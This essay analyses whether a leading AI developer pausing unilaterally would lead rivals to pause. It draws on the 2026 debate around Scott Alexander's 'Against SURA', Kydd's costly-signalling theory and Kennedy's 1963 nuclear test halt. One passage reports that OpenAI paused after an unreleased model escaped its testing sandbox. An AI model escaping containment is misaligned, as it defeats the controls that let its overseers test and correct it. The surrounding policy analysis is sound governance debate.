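We also can't know what would have happened without the July statement. Anthropic might have delayed its training anyway to protect its model from theft. Or, if its rivals had stayed silent, it might have decided that a six-week delay was too expensive.

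Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic postponed its pretraining run from November to January, and Amodei said he would postpone it further if necessary. If a rival overtakes Anthropic during the delay, we will learn whether Anthropic still waits.

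## Whether one developer stopping first would lead others to stop

Anthropic's six-week delay was a small sacrifice. In November 2026, writers on AI safety argued about a much larger one, in which a company stops building something it believes is dangerous, even if its rivals continue.

Scott Alexander, whose essay spread the name "Moloch" for collective traps, opposed stopping unilaterally in a LessWrong post, *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Under his definition of SURA, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies that take the danger from AI seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously should resign, including those who work on safety. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to keep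 racing.

Alexander's first choice is a pause that all the companies and governments agree to. In his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a joint pause keeps explaining that China would have to slow down too, but an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. Alexander's second choice is a pause that just the most safety-minded companies agree to.

Alexander objects to SURA because he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and he wants careful people to be in a good position if it doesn't. He calls the fallback Plan C, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the careful companies race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes really dangerous, they pause together and put all their effort into making one AI safe, then release it at the last moment before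 the others catch up. A company that stopped years earlier, or whose most worried employees had all resigned, could not do this.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, takes Alexander's side. He argues that precautions require time and money, so companies can take them only if they have a lead. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would waste the lead. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says this did not influence his views.

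### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving describes a company that stops training its most advanced models and perhaps also stops smaller experiments on capabilities. It keeps its staff and moves them to products and to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If this does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

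Some invented numbers illustrate how much the option to resume matters. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent if a careful company stays in the race, 30 per cent if it leaves for good and the others carry on, and 5 per cent if everyone stops. Leaving for good then reduces the risk only if the chance that the others will follow is above 40 per cent. Now suppose the company resumes after a few months if nobody follows, and the lost ground raises the risk only to 21 per cent. Pausing then reduces the risk if the chance that the others will follow is above about 6 per cent.

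Stopping for a few months may add more risk than that, because a leading company could lose its whole lead. If this raised the risk to 25 per cent, the chance of others following would have to be above 25 per cent. But these figures assume that the race is safer with the careful company in it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team usually makes a race more dangerous. If that were true here, leaving would help even if nobody followed.

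Decker also objects that nobody will ever be certain that alignment has succeeded, so a pause until then would never end. This objection applies to a pause that would end only with proof of safety, but Irving's company would resume much sooner if its rivals ignored the pause.

Irving argues that a promise to pause if rivals do is no easier to obtain than an unconditional pause, although it may seem to ask less of the company. To keep such a promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies do not usually do. A joint pause also needs a definition that suits everybody, whereas a company acting alone can define the pause around its own teams and projects and work out a common definition with others later.

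Irving's plan only partly avoids this difficulty, because the company must still decide whether its rivals have paused too. But by then it can look at what they did during its own pause as well as what they promised.

### Racing to make the race safe

Mowshowitz thinks that, morally, people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue, and should ideally tell others to stop too. He also disagrees with Alexander about the likely results, because he expects reasonable versions of stopping to help on balance even if no global pause followed. He accepts that the world as a whole should prepare for a global pause to fail, but not that every person or company must do so. Both men want a global pause and think it may well fail, so they are closer than the title of Mowshowitz's post suggests.

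Buterin objects that Plan C closely resembles the race it is supposed to make safe. He says Alexander's argument is much more thoughtful than an openly nationalistic argument for American dominance in AI, but that in practice both amount to the claim that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He prefers a principle he learned from Alexander's essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way.

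Plan C does badly by this standard because any developer can decide that it is the careful one, as the founders of OpenAI and then of Anthropic did. If every developer trusts itself more than its rivals, they can all follow Plan C and still end up in an ordinary race.

Alexander replied that failing to reach an agreement is no reason for the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his examples. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he would not ask one country to give them up while its enemies kept theirs.

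Pace offers a different nuclear analogy. Suppose firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone on Earth. One country is secretly building enough of them to blackmail the world, and a second starts building its own to seize power first. Pace asks whether someone who had stopped the first country should reward the second or punish it too.

The analogies differ mainly in how dangerous it would be for the better side to win. A Ukrainian victory would not threaten to destroy Ukraine, but a careful company could still lose control of its AI. Alexander's analogies are closer to the truth if being careful greatly reduces that risk, and Pace's are closer if it makes little difference.

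### What a pause tells a rival

Rivals will follow a pause only if it changes what they believe. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and later work, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a state can convince another that it is trustworthy by making a concession that an untrustworthy state would not make. The concession must therefore be large, but not so large that a trustworthy state would also refuse to make it. His main example was Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawal of Soviet troops and tanks from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who planned to attack the West would have wanted to keep them there.

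The tables in the first section show why a concession can fail to prove A's honesty even when making it lowers A's payoff. Suppose an honest A has the payoffs of the assurance game and a dishonest A has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will race, leaving A with 2, unless A makes a concession that wins its trust. If B restrains itself, an honest A would do the same and get 4, a gain of 2, while a dishonest A would race and get 5, a gain of 3. If the concession lowers both payoffs by the same amount, the dishonest A has more reason to make it. A convincing concession must therefore lower an honest A's payoff by less than 2 and a dishonest A's by more than 3.

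A pause can meet this test if it hurts a company that only wants to win more than one that cares about safety. Both lose the same ground, but the first may lose what it values most, while the second minds less and gets several months of safety research in return.

This creates a problem for Irving. Moving staff to products makes a pause easier, but also for an insincere company that wants good publicity or is short of chips. A sincere company would do better to give up the work that matters most for winning and keep the rest.

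Rivals must also be able to tell why a developer paused. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pause in August came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Rivals learned little about OpenAI's motives from that pause, because even a company determined to win would have had reason to stop after such an escape.

Other developers must also be able to see that the pause is real. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use their computing power and publish the totals. In their illustration, a company that is not slowing down uses 66 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research. One that is slowing down uses 20 per cent for that research and 51 per cent to serve customers. They concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown,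 because companies would be under great pressure to cheat, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side announce a series of concessions, starting with small ones, and invite the other to respond. It should carry out the first few on schedule even if the other side does not respond. Each concession should be easy to check and leave the side making it able to defend itself. If the other side responds, the concessions get larger. A single small step proves little by Kydd's standard, but a long series requires a large sacrifice from a side that is only pretending to cooperate.

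### Kennedy's halt to nuclear tests

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced something close to Irving's pause. He said the United States would not resume testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another state did so first.

Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming most Western radio broadcasts. Within a week, Nikita Khrushchev had welcomed the speech and said that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called these exchanges "the Kennedy experiment", and they became the standard example of Osgood's method.

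Kennedy's halt may not have caused the rest. He gave up very little, because both countries had carried out large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and neither had tested in the atmosphere since December. The Soviet concession on bombers was also small, because bombers were becoming less important as missiles improved. By Kydd's standard, neither concession should have been very reassuring. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the Soviet Union had already agreed to talks in Moscow about a test ban, so a treaty might have followed anyway. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to seek better relations with the West.

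An earlier attempt had gone worse. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union began again that autumn. All three had stopped by early November, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with a large series it had prepared during talks on a ban.

Kennedy's offer was also easier to check than an AI company's would be. Aircraft could collect fallout from atmospheric tests far from the test sites, whereas a secret training run leaves nothing similar to collect. The Soviet Union also would not have won the arms race by cheating with a few tests. The treaty did not end that race, as both sides continued testing underground for decades.

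### A signal to China

The AI Futures Project favours a similar approach on a national scale. Lifland writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. Development would resume only if they failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and it would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

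A national pause would give up part of the United States' short lead over China. A government that cared only about winning would be reluctant to do that, so Chinese leaders would have some evidence that the United States cared about more than winning. A pause by one company would be much weaker evidence, because other American companies could carry on. Even with a national pause, Chinese leaders might wonder whether the next president would reverse it.

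Amodei rejects this plan. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop, though, if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The choice depends a good deal on what China is doing now. China's published plans suggest that it is not yet racing towards superintelligence. If so, it would have less to give up by agreeing early.

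If China answered a pause by offering limits that outsiders could check, the AI Futures Project's case would be much stronger. Amodei's case would be much stronger if Chinese developers instead used the time to spend more on the most advanced models.

### What would favour each side

If the leading companies stopped, trailing companies might slow down as they caught up, because they would have nothing new to copy. Followers can save a lot of work by copying published methods and training their models on leading models' answers. Decker assumes that they would keep going at full speed. A slowdown among trailing companies as they caught up during a pause would support Irving, while a trailing company overtaking the leader and pulling away would support Alexander and Decker.

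Plan C instead assumes that a company will give up its lead when that lead is worth most to its investors and its government. Anthropic's delay is modest evidence that a leading company might do so. But delaying for six weeks in 2026 is much easier than stopping just short of superintelligence, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic is pursuing even Alexander's plans as well as it could. The disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would provide more evidence. Staying in the race would be easier to defend if leading companies moved computing power from capabilities to safety as their models became more dangerous. If the share they used for capabilities kept rising, Buterin's comparison would look right.

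The two sides also disagree about how much influence people keep after they resign. Mowshowitz thinks that resigning from a leading company and raising the alarm obviously works. Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on it, but he later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, including a test ban. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. That influence took many years to build, and AI developers may not have that long. Resignations that quickly led to new laws or changes in company policy would favour SURA. Alexander would have the better case for asking people to stay if the companies replaced those who left with less careful people and carried on as before.
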